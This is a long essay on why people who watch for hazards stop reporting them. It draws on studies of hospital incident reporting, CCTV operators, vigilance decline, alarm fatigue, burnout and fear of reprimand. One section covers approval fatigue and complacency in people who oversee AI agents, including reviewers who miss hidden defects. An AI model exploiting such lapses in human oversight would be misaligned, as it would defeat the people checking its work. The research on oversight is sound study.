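The example also treats every unanswered alert as a failure, though the recipient may have acted without telling the monitor. If a recipient never reports back, silence is equally likely whether or not they acted, so it isn't evidence of either. A monitor who knew this would still expect an 80% chance of action after 12 unanswered alerts. One who mistook silence for inaction would do the arithmetic correctly but count 12 failures, and so would expect a 24% chance.

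### Duty and professional identity

Many monitors would object that they report hazards because it is their job, or because they would feel guilty otherwise, without weighing up alerts in this way.

There is good evidence that such motives are common. *Policy implementers’ perspectives of the implementation of the national guidelines* (Dlaba, Scheepers and colleagues, 2026) draws on 23 focus groups with 123 staff at three public hospitals in South Africa. Staff who were motivated to report incidents mostly attributed this to their personal values and professional accountability. One physiotherapist said they would report even an incident nobody else had seen, because otherwise "I will not be able to sleep at night".

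We could add duty to the calculation as a benefit that doesn't depend on the recipient. If a clear conscience is worth 0.5 units, the break-even chance in the example falls from 25% to 12.5%, and the monitor keeps reporting until the 28th unactioned alert. If it is worth more than 1 unit, the monitor never stops. But adding duty could make the theory impossible to refute, because we could attribute any monitor's persistence to duty and any silence to futility. To avoid that, researchers would have to measure monitors' sense of duty before their alerts started to go unactioned.

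A monitor can also satisfy a sense of duty even if the alert has no effect. One who reports to have a clear conscience, or to be able to prove later that they gave a warning, has achieved this as soon as they submit the form. In the South African hospitals, staff recalled that managers had introduced the reporting guidelines with warnings about litigation. Nurses and doctors often preferred to record an incident in the patient's notes, which felt familiar and safer than a system that sent their report to the national level. Such a note creates a record, but it may never reach anyone who could fix the cause, for example by buying a better bed. A monitor could therefore keep doing the paperwork out of duty after losing interest in whether it prevents anything.

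### Work that nobody uses

The calculation assumes that people put in less effort when they expect nothing to come of it, though someone who is paid the same either way might not care. Several experiments have tested this assumption with dull tasks unrelated to danger.

Ariely, Kamenica and Prelec (2008), in *Man's search for meaning*, gave 104 MIT students sheets of random letters and asked them to find ten places on each sheet where the letter s appeared twice in a row. The first sheet paid 55 cents, and each further sheet paid 5 cents less than the one before. The students could stop at any time, so the number of sheets they completed showed how little money they would work for.

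The experiment randomly assigned students to three groups. In the acknowledged group, students wrote their names on the sheets, and the experimenter looked over each sheet and filed it in a folder. In the ignored group, students didn't write their names, and the experimenter put each sheet on a tall pile without looking at it. In the shredded group, the experimenter put each sheet straight into a shredder. The instructions described in advance what would happen to the students' work.

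| Group | Students | Average sheets completed | Average pay for the last sheet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged | 35 | 9.03 | 14.85 cents |
| Ignored | 35 | 6.77 | 26.14 cents |
| Shredded | 34 | 6.34 | 28.29 cents |

Students in the acknowledged group completed about a third more sheets than those in the ignored group, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance (one-sided p < 0.001). Almost half of the acknowledged group carried on until the pay reached zero. Leaving the work unread reduced the number of sheets completed nearly as much as shredding it did. The ignored and shredded groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.24), but with about 35 students in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a small difference.

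This is harder to explain as a simple response to money because no one checked the sheets in the ignored and shredded groups when they were handed in. Students in those groups could have collected the pay for unfinished sheets, so a purely selfish student should have handed in more sheets there, not fewer. Ariely and colleagues later went through the surviving sheets and found no cheating in the acknowledged or ignored group, but they could not check the shredded sheets.

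For monitors, the main limitation is that nobody acted on the sheets in any group. In the acknowledged group, the experimenter only looked briefly at each sheet and put it in a folder. The experiment therefore tested attention rather than action, and it can't separate the effect of that look from the effect of students writing their names on the sheets. If the result carries over, a recipient who reads every alert and rejects most of them might discourage monitors less than one who never reads them. The students also knew from the start what would happen to their sheets, so the experiment is evidence about how people respond to futile work, but not about how long they take to decide that work is futile.

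In a second experiment, 40 male students at Harvard built small Lego figures for a fee that started at $2.00 and fell by 11 cents with each figure. Half of them had their finished figures left on the desk. For the other half, the experimenter took each figure apart while the student built the next one, then handed back the same pieces. The first group built 10.6 figures on average and the second built 7.2 (p = 0.005).

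The Lego experiment also suggests that faster builders lose the most motivation when their work is undone. Among students whose figures stayed on the desk, those who built their first figure faster went on to build more (a correlation of 0.454). Among those who saw their figures dismantled, speed did not reliably predict how many they built (−0.274). If the same is true of monitors, ignoring their alerts may waste the advantage of having skilled ones. This evidence is weak, because each group had only 20 students. Ariely and colleagues also paid other people to guess the result, and most guessed the direction correctly but expected a difference about half as large as the real one. Managers may likewise underestimate how much ignoring alerts discourages their staff.

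Some of Ariely's other work has not held up. In 2002, he and Klaus Wertenbroch published a well-known experiment which found that evenly spaced deadlines improved people's proofreading. Hyndman and Bisin (2025), in *Replication of "Procrastination, Deadlines, And Performance"*, repeated it with 124 participants and found that deadlines had a negligible effect, as they had in a nearly identical attempt with 120 participants a year earlier. They also note that a journal has retracted at least one of Ariely's influential papers. This is a reason not to rely much on the exact numbers from the letter-searching and Lego experiments, and to give more weight to similar results from other researchers, though it isn't direct evidence about those experiments, which had different co-authors and a different subject.

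Dana Chandler and Adam Kapelner ran one such experiment, *Breaking Monotony with Meaning* (2013), with about 2,500 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The workers labelled cells in medical images. Some were told that they were marking tumour cells to help medical researchers, some were told nothing about the purpose, and some were told that their labels would be thrown away. Workers who thought they were helping researchers labelled more images than those told nothing, at about the same quality. Those who expected their labels to be thrown away labelled as many images as those told nothing, but less accurately.

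This differs from the result at MIT, where people did less work when it was pointless. It is also more worrying for monitoring, because labelling images resembles what many monitors do. If monitors responded the same way, they would review as many cases as before but less well, and a manager who counted completed reviews would not notice the decline.

Real monitors usually learn that their work was useless only after doing it. Adrian Chadi, Sabrina Jeworrek and Vanessa Mechtel studied that situation in *When the Meaning of Work Has Disappeared* (2017). A project had been unexpectedly cancelled, so they could truthfully tell some employees that a job they had already finished no longer served a purpose. Those employees put much less effort into their later work. Effort did not decline when the researchers also gave employees another reason why the finished job had been worthwhile.

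The result fits futility if the employees took the cancelled project as a sign that their next work would be wasted too. However, the effect also depended on how trusting the employees were and how inclined they were to reciprocate good or bad treatment, so some may have worked less because they felt badly treated by the employer. A monitor could also be resentful rather than pessimistic. Evidence that the recipient now acts on alerts might then not be enough to re-engage them without some repair to the relationship.

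### Missing feedback in hospitals

Hospital staff who report incidents often give reasons that closely match the calculation. Many of them watch over patients, and their reports usually go to a manager who can make changes. But these reports mostly concern errors and hazards already discovered rather than emergencies in progress, so the findings apply only partly to live monitoring.

Koskiniemi, Syyrilä and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Features of Patient Safety Incident Reporting Software*, surveyed 755 users of incident-reporting software in two Finnish regions. The survey asked about the software, but 52 people used the free-text boxes to describe problems with what happened to reports afterwards. The researchers divided these comments into 65 coded pieces of text:

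| Complaint | Pieces of text |
|---|---|
| Reports rarely lead to concrete change | 19 |
| Staff do not discuss reports or learn from them together | 14 |
| Reporters get no feedback | 12 |
| Blame or fear of consequences | 7 |
| Processing takes too long | 6 |
| Managers play down the incidents | 4 |
| Processing is not objective | 3 |

Complaints about missing change or missing feedback make up almost half of the total and outnumber complaints about blame by more than four to one. This is some evidence, though not strong, that futility is a more common grievance than fear. The survey had no question about either, one person could contribute several pieces of text, and people who feared blame may have been reluctant to write about it.

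The complaints about change and about feedback also overlap less than they seem to. Some reporters believed that nothing happened, while others didn't know whether anything had. One wrote that reporters usually never learn whether anyone has processed the report. A monitor who doesn't know has less reason to doubt that reports lead to action than one who has watched the same hazard recur. Respondents also disliked the software's automatic thank-you message, which confirms that the report has arrived but not that a person has read it.

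Their pessimism may be justified. Koskiniemi and colleagues cite an earlier study in which only 3% of processed incident reports included a written recommendation for preventing a recurrence. Managers may fix hazards without writing a recommendation, so the rate of action could be higher. But if it were 3%, reporting would be worthwhile only if fixing a hazard was worth more than 33 times the effort of making a report.

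The staff whom Dlaba and colleagues interviewed were more explicit about the effect on motivation. One doctor described filling in hundreds of incident forms while the same incidents kept happening, and concluded that "you lose motivation". Another said that patients fell because the beds were broken and the hospital had no money for new ones, which made reporting the falls seem pointless. Whoever received those reports may have read and agreed with all of them. A manager without a budget can be as unresponsive as one who doesn't care, and reminders won't fix the lack of money.

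The doctor with the hundreds of forms was nevertheless "still filling them in today", three years after first reporting the same problems. People can sincerely say that reporting has become demotivating and still do it, so complaints about motivation are a poor substitute for counts of what people report. Other staff had never been very willing to report. At two of the three hospitals, doctors said they reported incidents only if a senior colleague asked them to. The form was long, and some staff feared a disciplinary hearing. Both could keep people from reporting even if managers responded well.

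Pharmacists at these hospitals, by contrast, recorded minor medication errors in their own file, and at one hospital they compiled them monthly and presented them at a quarterly meeting. They preferred to sort out prescribing errors with the doctors immediately rather than send a form to the national system. We would expect this of people who doubted the national system but not their own ability to get things fixed, though going straight to the doctors may also just have been quicker.

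Managers who receive reports describe the problem similarly. *Experiences from ten years of incident reporting in health care* (Carlfjord, Öhrn and Gunnarsson, 2018) interviewed nine heads of department at three Swedish hospitals and held discussions with nine of the coordinators who process the reports. One head of department said that seeing benefits would motivate staff to report, but that if reports did not lead to improvements, "the next time we will not report". This matches the futility account almost exactly, although it was a prediction rather than an observation. Those interviewed also thought that too little followed from the reports. Yet they said that staff had become keener to report over the ten years, and that doctors, who reported less than other groups, were reporting more. Dissatisfaction with the response evidently doesn't always reduce reporting. It may not have done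 so here because the hospitals had become less inclined to blame individuals.

Another story from the Swedish interviews shows a weakness in the Beta model. Staff "assailed" one department with incident reports until it bought new equipment, which solved the problem. The model treats each alert as a separate trial with the same chance of success, so ten unactioned alerts about one hazard should make the monitor less hopeful about the eleventh. But recipients sometimes act because the alerts have piled up. A monitor who believes this has a reason to keep reporting after repeated failures, at least when the hazard won't go away. That reason is much weaker when a patient's heart is slowing, because a response to the tenth alert would come too late.

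### CCTV operators and the police

Camera operators are a useful case because they can often see what the recipient does. After radioing the police, a CCTV operator can watch the street to see whether a patrol car arrives, while a telemetry technician who rings a ward may hear nothing back and not know whether anyone acted. A camera operator who decides that calls are futile therefore has better evidence than most monitors.

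For *Behind the Camera*, Baillie (2019) interviewed operators who monitored five towns in northern England from a council control room. They found it hard to get through to the police by radio on weekend nights, when fights were most likely. One operator kept pressing the button to report a stabbing, and once the message got through, the police took 20 minutes to arrive. Another had reported a group fighting with knives. The group scattered when officers appeared, and the police declared there were no offences, even though they had a description of a man with a six-inch blade and knew which way he had gone. When a third operator reported what looked like the theft of a mobility scooter at two in the morning, the police control room asked why the operator thought it was stolen.

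This irritated the operators, but they did not describe giving up. One told Baillie that when the police couldn't come, the operators collected what evidence they could and dealt with the incident afterwards. For minor trouble, they used a radio link to shops and security guards, who sometimes came when the police did not. These are sensible responses when the police are unlikely to act. Camera footage was more likely to be useful than a live call. According to the control room's figures, about 62% of police requests for footage in 2017/18 produced something useful.

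The operators' explanations for the poor response may have helped them stay engaged. Two of them blamed a shortage of officers and how the force was organised rather than the officers. The police had moved their custody suite 22 miles away, so a single arrest could take a patrol car out of town for hours. Operators who understand this can predict which calls will fail and needn't conclude that nobody values their work. A supportive manager, a recent pay rise and, for many, a background in police or security work may also have helped. Baillie worked for the same council, which probably made access easier but may have discouraged colleagues from admitting that they had stopped paying attention. Interviews in one control room cannot show how closely the operators watched.

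Smith (2016), in *Life through a Lens*, gives a bleaker account, based on a two-year study of CCTV operators in the UK. Some operators felt profoundly powerless, and many became disillusioned. Smith attributes the powerlessness to their distance from the violence and suicides they saw on screen and could not stop. That would be distressing even if the police answered every call, so the finding suggests that monitors can feel powerless even when the recipients of their alerts are doing everything possible. It isn't evidence about unanswered calls in particular.

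Operators may also report less for reasons unrelated to motivation. *Not the Usual Suspects* (2010), a study of 13 control rooms that drew on interviews with 38 operators and 13 managers, found too many cameras, too few operators, poor recordings and poor communication between organisations. An operator with too many screens will miss incidents no matter how responsive the police are.

*The effects of merging proactive CCTV monitoring with directed police patrol* (Piza, Caplan and colleagues, 2014) describes an experiment in Newark, New Jersey, that came close to testing whether a reliable response changes what operators do. The experiment added an extra operator to watch particular cameras and set aside two patrol cars to respond only to what that operator found. Proactive use of the cameras increased, and violent crime and disorder fell. But an extra operator would probably have increased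 the use of the cameras whether or not the police came, so the experiment can't show that a guaranteed response made anyone try harder. Separating the two effects would require another group of cameras with the extra operator but only the usual police response.

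## Fatigue, burnout and complacency

Monitors can also disengage when recipients act on every alert. Long watches, frequent false alarms, chronic stress and long periods without a failure can each reduce a monitor's effort, and each needs a different remedy.

| Form | What happens | What should relieve it |
|---|---|---|
| Vigilance decline | The monitor detects fewer dangers as a watch goes on, often within half an hour | Short breaks, interruptions, feedback on performance |
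| Mental fatigue | Hours of sustained effort reduce performance or the willingness to continue | Rest and sleep |
| Alarm fatigue | The monitor responds less to a machine's alarms because most have been false or unimportant | Fewer false alarms |
| Burnout | Chronic stress at work leaves the monitor exhausted, cynical and feeling ineffective | Changes to whatever causes the stress |
| Complacency | The monitor checks less because the system has gone a long time without failing | Experience of failures, real or staged |

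Of these problems, only mental fatigue is ordinary tiredness. A technician who returns from two weeks' holiday will be rested but will still know that most of the alarms are false. A monitor can have several of these problems at once, and unactioned alerts may make some of them worse. It is therefore hard to say how much of their disengagement is the recipient's fault.

### The decline over a watch

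During the Second World War, British aircrews flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay, watching radar screens for German submarines. They were well trained and had obvious reasons to care, but they missed more signals the longer they watched. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review of research on monitoring, recounts that the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem. In Mackworth's "clock test", people watched a pointer move in steps and reported the occasional double step. Their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour, then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session. Later experiments using many other tasks found a similar pattern. The decline is usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it comes in the first 15.

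Mackworth also looked for remedies, and *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) summarises the results. A half-hour break or a telephone call could reduce or eliminate the decline, and so could telling people how well they were doing. Urging them to be especially attentive had no effect. In a 1958 experiment by another researcher, a 30-second interruption every five minutes markedly reduced the decline.

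A decline in vigilance that starts within minutes probably doesn't reflect a considered judgement about whoever receives the alerts. Jumping spiders show a similar decline, which caffeine reduces, so at least part of the decline in people probably doesn't depend on what they think of their employer.

The result about feedback is still relevant to unactioned alerts, because in many vigilance experiments people report signals and hear nothing back, much like a monitor whose recipient never replies. A monitor's attention may therefore fade faster within each watch when the recipient is unresponsive. The size of the effect probably varies between people, since *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* (Robison, Flores and Rudd, 2026) reports that the benefit of feedback depends on cognitive ability. This kind of feedback is about how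 people are performing, not whether anyone has acted, so a recipient who replied "false alarm, but thanks" might help almost as much as one who fixed something.

### Depletion, boredom or a higher threshold

Psychologists have argued for decades about why performance declines. Depletion theories hold that watching for rare signals is hard work and uses up limited mental resources. The review *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* supports this with experiments in which performance declined more on harder tasks, and with evidence that sleep deprivation worsens the decline. Boredom theories hold that the task is too monotonous to hold attention, so the mind wanders. *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance* points out that early versions had trouble explaining why people find these tasks effortful, tiring and stressful. Later versions,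 which emphasise mind wandering, explain this better.

Researchers have also disagreed about whether watchers lose sensitivity or raise their reporting threshold. In 1963, Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found a higher reporting threshold and no loss of sensitivity, while Jane Mackworth and M. M. Taylor found a loss of sensitivity. A 1995 review of 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies seemed to settle the matter, because sensitivity had fallen in the vast majority of those conditions.

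Thomson, Besner and Smilek argued in 2016 that much of this loss could be an artefact. When people raise their threshold for reporting a target, both correct and false reports should become rarer. But people make almost no false reports in an easy task, so only the correct ones can fall, and the standard calculation treats this as a loss of sensitivity. To test this, the researchers asked people to pick out the names of four-legged creatures from a stream of words. For one group, they included the names of creatures without four legs, which are easier to report by mistake. When they compared only these names with the true targets, the threshold still rose over time but sensitivity didn't fall.

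Recent studies have estimated the changes by varying signal strength. In *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, McCarley and Yamani (2021) tested 99 young adults and found a higher threshold, lower sensitivity and more frequent lapses of attention. In *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement*, McCarley, Gyles and colleagues (2026) again found changes in threshold and lapses, and also in guessing, but not in sensitivity. Klein and Feltmate think it would be wrong to rule out sensitivity losses in every task. The evidence for a rising threshold is stronger because studies on both sides of the dispute have found one.

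The threshold may rise because people sensibly adjust their expectations. They often start an experiment expecting more signals than there are, and they report less as they learn the true rate. An analysis of 30 studies supported this explanation. The futility account also implies a rising threshold, so a monitor who reports less over time might be discouraged or might have learned that danger is rare. Timing can help distinguish the two, because a threshold that rises within the first half hour of every watch and resets after a break is unlikely to result from months of alerts that were not acted on.

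### How many patients one person can watch

Monitors outside the laboratory often have far more to watch than a single dial. *Patient Load Effects on Response Time to Critical Arrhythmias in Cardiac Telemetry* (Segall, Hobbs and colleagues, 2015) reports a randomised trial of workload in which 42 telemetry technicians and nurses each watched 16, 24, 32, 40 or 48 patients for four hours. They also documented events and telephoned reports, as they would at work. Most of the heart traces were recordings of real patients, but one simulated patient went into ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic heart rhythm that is quickly fatal without treatment.

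Participants with more patients took longer to report the emergency. Those watching 48 patients also failed to report it within 20 seconds significantly more often than those in any other group. This is good evidence that 48 patients are too many for one person. The evidence that 40 are safe is weaker, because each group had only eight or nine people and the trial could easily have missed a smaller difference. A registry entry for a related study, *Effect of Monitoring System Design on Response Time to Cardiac Arrhythmias*, gives a range of 16 to 72 patients per watcher in real hospitals.

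The trial is less informative about fatigue because it varied the number of patients rather than the length of the watch. Someone with 48 traces to scan might be slow from the first minute. The sessions were also short compared with monitor technicians' 12-hour shifts, according to Virginia Tech Carilion, a medical research centre. A rested technician would still have too many patients, so the remedy for overload is fewer patients rather than longer breaks.

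A smaller study shows that people can feel more tired without performing worse. Sanghavi, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Monitoring Technician Performance in High-Fidelity Simulations of Remote Patient Monitoring*, had 12 technicians watch 36 simulated patients for an hour. The technicians' workload ratings rose from 38 to 64 out of 100, but their performance did not change significantly. It was poor throughout, with only 52% of responses correct. They recognised the most urgent alarms in 9 seconds on average, but took 13 minutes to notice silent, low-priority on-screen messages.

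This fits some older experiments in which people watched between 6 and 36 sources at once for several hours. Their performance declined little or not at all, but they missed many signals from the start. A manager who looked only for a decline would conclude that such a monitor was performing well.

### Fatigue as a sign that effort isn't paying off

Newer theories treat the decline as a decision. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, describe accounts in which people continually weigh the value of staying on a task against the value of other things their minds could be doing. This suggests that fatigue may itself be a signal that the effort isn't worthwhile. It would then be more like a prompt to find something better to do than a measure of how much energy is left.

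If so, ignored alerts can cause fatigue. In the invented example from the discussion of futility, sending an alert had an expected gain of 2.20 units at first, 1.00 after three unactioned alerts and 0.78 after four. If close watching turns up one hazard every two hours, an hour of watching is worth half as much, or 1.10, 0.50 and 0.39 units respectively. If letting the mind wander is worth 0.50 units an hour, the monitor's attention starts to drift after the fourth unactioned alert. The monitor will still report any danger they happen to notice, since alerts remain worth sending until twelve have failed. Watching would therefore decline well before reporting does, and the monitor might experience the change as tiredness rather than as a decision.

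On this account, fatigue and futility overlap. A monitor worn out by alerts that no one acts on should become more alert on learning that a responsive recipient has taken over, even without rest. Rest should bring only brief relief if the recipient stays the same. Depletion theories imply the reverse, because learning about a new recipient does not restore depleted resources.

The evidence is mixed. Lupiáñez and colleagues cite two studies in which greater motivation and interest reduced both the decline in performance and the growth in distraction. This fits the idea that people decide to disengage, although a depletion theorist could reply that motivated people push harder despite being tired. Mackworth's telephone call is harder to reconcile with depletion theories, because a call seems unlikely to restore much mental energy. But sleep loss harms performance, which suggests that there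 are also real limits. Klein and Feltmate expect several of these processes to operate at once, to different degrees in different situations. None of these experiments varied whether anyone acted on a watcher's reports, so the claim that ignored alerts tire monitors remains an inference.

### How false alerts wear out the recipient

Much of what is called alarm fatigue may be learning rather than fatigue. *Comparison of Postoperative Continuous Wireless Cardiac Rhythm Monitoring with Traditional Telemetry* cites a study of low-risk emergency department patients with chest pain who were connected to heart monitors. The monitors raised an average of 4.7 alarms an hour, but monitoring changed the care of only 0.2% of patients. Staff who stop running to each alarm under those conditions have reasonably concluded that the alarms rarely lead to a change in care. People whose safety alerts are not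 acted on may likewise reasonably conclude that the recipient is unlikely to respond.

*Alarms Research*, from the American medical technology association AAMI, reports that patients on hospital wards generated an average of 96 alarms a day, so someone responsible for 40 patients would face about 160 an hour. In a sample of 30 patients, only 34% of the most critical alarms, those for lethal heart rhythms, were true, compared with 63% of those one level down. Staff would have had more reason to doubt the most critical alarms than the less serious ones. Raising the upper limit for heart rate from 120 to 130 beats a minute would have removed more than half of the heart-rate alarms.

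Recipients can tire of a monitor's alerts in the same way, and then each person can add to the other's fatigue. The monitor in the opening example sends 9 true alerts and about 50 false ones in a month. If the recipient has time to look into only 20 of them and picks those at random, about three of the true alerts get a response and six don't, even though the recipient never decided to ignore the monitor.

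If a monitor reacts by sending every alert twice and the recipient can't spot the duplicates, the chance that a given hazard gets a response falls from 34% to 31%, because some of the recipient's 20 checks go to hazards already investigated. A monitor who instead raises the reporting threshold might send only 7 true alerts and 10 false ones, with no change in sensitivity. The recipient can then investigate all 17, so seven hazards get a response instead of three.

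Sending fewer alerts can thus make everyone safer, but this approach can easily fail. To raise the threshold sensibly, the monitor needs to know which alerts were false, and an exhausted recipient may not reply. The recipient also has to notice that the alerts have improved, and will not if they have stopped opening them. A discouraged monitor might also keep raising the threshold until only the most obvious emergencies trigger an alert.

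Hospital emergency calls show how alerts can stall as they pass from one person to another. *Clinician Perspectives of Barriers to Effective Implementation of a Rapid Response System* (Rihari-Thomas, DiGiacomo and colleagues, 2017) reports on focus groups with 21 doctors and 13 nurses at an Australian hospital where staff made 250 to 400 rapid-response calls a month. Each patient's own medical team responded first, partly to spread the work, with the intensive care team in reserve, whereas many hospitals send a single emergency team to such calls.

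The protocol required a senior doctor at each call, but junior doctors said they were often first at the bedside and occasionally the only ones there. One still felt anxious whenever the pager went off. Nurses said that junior doctors hesitated to call for senior help, especially at night, because they were afraid of angering specialists who might think the call unnecessary. One nurse said the juniors would eventually call if nurses kept pushing, but that this was very difficult on shifts without experienced nurses in charge.

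The junior doctor in this situation is both a recipient and a monitor, because they receive the nurse's alert and must then alert a specialist. If too many unnecessary calls have made the specialist irritable, the junior doctor may not pass on a valid alert. The nurse then sees a recipient who won't escalate and may never learn why. The focus groups show reluctance to disturb specialists but don't establish that unnecessary calls had made the specialists irritable. The juniors' inexperience and fear may explain this reluctance as much as anyone's fatigue does.

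### Burnout in security teams

Burnout develops more slowly than the decline during a watch. The psychologist Christina Maslach and colleagues describe it as a response to chronic stress at work with three parts: exhaustion, cynicism (growing indifference to the work or the people involved) and inefficacy (a sense of not accomplishing anything). A monitor whose alerts never lead to action has an obvious reason to feel ineffective, so burnout may be one way that unactioned alerts cause disengagement. But a heavy workload can also exhaust a monitor whose alerts all get a prompt response.

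Sundaramurthy, Bardas and colleagues (2015), in *A Human Capital Model for Mitigating Security Analyst Burnout*, studied a company's security operations centre for six months using anthropological methods. They concluded that burnout came from several vicious cycles of human, technical and managerial problems. Remedies that managers had tried, such as better career progression, seemed to treat only the symptoms. The same explanation fitted field notes from a university's security centre.

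The cycles matter because burnout also leads analysts to make poor judgements about security events. Unactioned alerts could feed such a cycle, because an analyst who feels ineffective may investigate less carefully and send worse reports, which gives recipients more reason to ignore the next one. Time off would relieve the analyst's exhaustion but would not stop this cycle.

Survey evidence on burnout is limited. *Human Performance in Security Operations* (Thimmaraju, Rispens and Ahn, 2025) reports high burnout in roughly a third of 19 people involved in security operations, but every question was optional and no burnout question received more than 11 answers. The eight people who answered a question about feeling worn out at the end of the day scored 84 out of 100 on average, compared with 48 among Danish human-service workers. Nine people answered a question about whether their work frustrated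 them, and they averaged 47, not far above the Danish figure of 39.

Eighteen of the 19 survey respondents were chief information security officers, who run security programmes rather than watch screens. The survey is therefore better evidence of fatigue among the people who receive reports than among the monitors who send them. Its questionnaire also concentrates on exhaustion, so it could miss analysts who still have energy but no longer believe their reports accomplish anything.

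### Approving what AI agents do

People who supervise AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks, often have more power than a telemetry technician. Many agents ask the user's permission before taking certain actions, and a refusal should stop the action. If these users disengage, it is unlikely to be because others failed to act on their alerts.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which users who face repeated requests stop paying close attention to what they approve. Some programmers treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, or assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. One described the routine as "stultifying". The paper argues a position and draws partly on such self-reports, so it doesn't show how common the problem is. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan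 and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, raises a related concern that when many agents work together, the demands of oversight could exceed people's capacity to intervene.

Approval fatigue probably combines several of the problems in the table. A user may be tired after hours of reviewing, or may have learned that most requests are harmless, as people do with frequent false alarms. Complacency adds to this if the agent has gone months without a serious mistake. In laboratory research, people detect a smaller share of signals when signals are rare, which gives some reason to expect complacency. People who practise with frequent signals also do better later, even if signals have become rare, so training on an error-prone agent might make someone better at overseeing a reliable one.

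People can miss errors even when they are still trying to find them. For *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), researchers observed 36 people overseeing AI agents. The participants ran tests and inspected the output, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, though their success at finding defects varied substantially. A record of their activity would have suggested diligent oversight. Visible failures could prompt closer inspection, but the effect didn't always last.

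Making an AI agent more reliable may weaken the incentive to watch it. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the Wharton business school, argue that the pay needed to keep people vigilant rises sharply as AI becomes more reliable, according to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative. Companies might then adopt AI more slowly, do without human review and accept occasional failures, or even prefer a less reliable system because it keeps people engaged.

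A simplified example shows how this could happen. Suppose an agent makes a harmful error on one task in ten, and a careful review takes the reviewer 1 unit of effort and always catches the error. The employer can't see whether a review took place, so it pays a bonus whenever a task turns out well. A reviewer who skips the review still collects the bonus nine times out of ten. Reviewing raises the chance of a bonus from 90% to 100%, so it is worthwhile only if the bonus is worth more than 10 units of effort. If the agent errs on one task in 1,000, the bonus has to be worth more than 1,000 units, and the employer pays it on almost every task.

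At that error rate, a review is worth its 1 unit of effort on average if an error causes a loss of more than 1,000 units. But the employer gains from paying the bonus only if the loss is more than a million units. Between those figures, review would be worth the effort, but an employer who relied on this bonus to get it would do better not to pay it. The example assumes that the reviewer has no sense of duty and that the employer can't check the work. To the reviewer, this resembles futility even though the employer acts on every alert, because 999 reviews in 1,000 change nothing.

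The employer could avoid the escalating cost by paying only for errors the reviewer catches. A bonus of just over 1,000 units would then cost little more than 1 unit per task on average. Someone would have to confirm each reported error, and the reviewer would still have about a 37% chance of checking 1,000 tasks without earning anything.

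## Passivity caused by punishment

A monitor may also withhold alerts because earlier ones brought blame, ridicule or other harm. This can happen even if the recipient acts on nearly every alert. For example, a night-shift nurse may be sure that a doctor would come if called, but still not call because the doctor would shout.

### Punishment and the absence of a response

In behavioural psychology, punishment is any consequence of an action that makes the action less likely in future, whether or not anyone intends it. A doctor's sigh is a punishment if it leads a nurse to call less often. A formal warning that doesn't reduce the nurse's calls is not a punishment in this sense.

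A monitor whose alert has no consequence loses only the effort of sending it. Punishment adds a second loss, which can outweigh a good chance of success. In the invented example from the discussion of futility, an alert takes 1 unit of effort, fixing the hazard is worth 4 units, and the recipient acts on 80% of alerts, so the expected gain is 2.20 units. If half of all alerts also bring a scolding that the monitor would give up 5 units to avoid, the expected gain drops by 2.50 units and becomes a loss of 0.30. The monitor then has reason to stay silent, even though the recipient would act on most alerts.

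Recipients often scold only when an alert turns out to be false, which gives the monitor a reason to wait for more evidence. If s is how sure the monitor is that the danger is real, and every false alert brings a scolding, an alert is worth sending if:

0.8 × 4 × s > 1 + 5 × (1 − s)

The monitor must then be 73% sure before reporting, compared with 31% if nobody scolds. The recipient is just as responsive in both cases.

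Passivity caused by punishment is nearly the opposite of learned helplessness, because a punished monitor has learned that reporting has consequences and that silence prevents them. Some critics similarly thought that animals given shocks had learned to hold still because struggling hurt.

### Watching without reporting

Nobody can scold a monitor for privately noticing a problem, so punishing reports should make monitors report less without making them notice less, at least at first. Fear of raising a false alert might even make them watch more closely, in search of proof. *Midwives’ experiences of performing maternal observations and escalating concerns* (Jeffery, Hewison and colleagues, 2017) cites research in which nurses delayed calling for help until they had discussed their concerns with senior colleagues, because they wanted to avoid a reprimand or looking foolish. These nurses were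 still watching for problems, since they had concerns to discuss.

A manager may find it hard to tell the frightened nurse from the inattentive one, since both send few alerts, but only the frightened nurse could say in a private conversation which patients were worrying. Written records may not help, because staff can alter them. Jeffery and colleagues also mention evidence that some nurses falsified patients' measurements to avoid triggering a call they considered unnecessary. Those nurses were acting on their own judgement rather than out of fear, but a frightened nurse could falsify measurements too, and the chart would then show no sign of a problem.

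A monitor who is punished for reporting may eventually become less attentive. Knowing about a hazard and not daring to report it is uncomfortable, and looking less closely is one way to avoid the discomfort. *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin, 2003) describes an information systems worker who raised a concern about company policies and was told to shut up and warned about becoming a troublemaker. He couldn't afford to lose the job, and described going into "a detached mode". He seems to have disengaged as well as withheld reports, though nobody measured whether he noticed fewer problems afterwards.

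### Nurses who call for help

Hospitals provide the most direct evidence. A nurse who sees a patient getting worse often has to call a rapid response team, usually with staff from intensive care, and the team reacts to the nurse immediately and personally. In many hospitals, staff decide when to call by using an early warning score, which adds up points for abnormal vital signs. The score ought to protect the caller, since the hospital has decided in advance that a call at that score is justified.

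Staff are nevertheless afraid to call the response team. *Why do healthcare professionals fail to escalate* (O'Neill, Clyne and colleagues, 2021) combined 18 interview and observation studies from seven countries, with 599 participants. In seven of the studies, staff described fear as a barrier to calling. They expected a reprimand from the response team or thought they would look stupid to colleagues. *Nurses' Perceptions of Their Non‐Technical Skills* (Archer, Rashidi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 24 studies from nine countries and found fear of retribution in nine of the studies.

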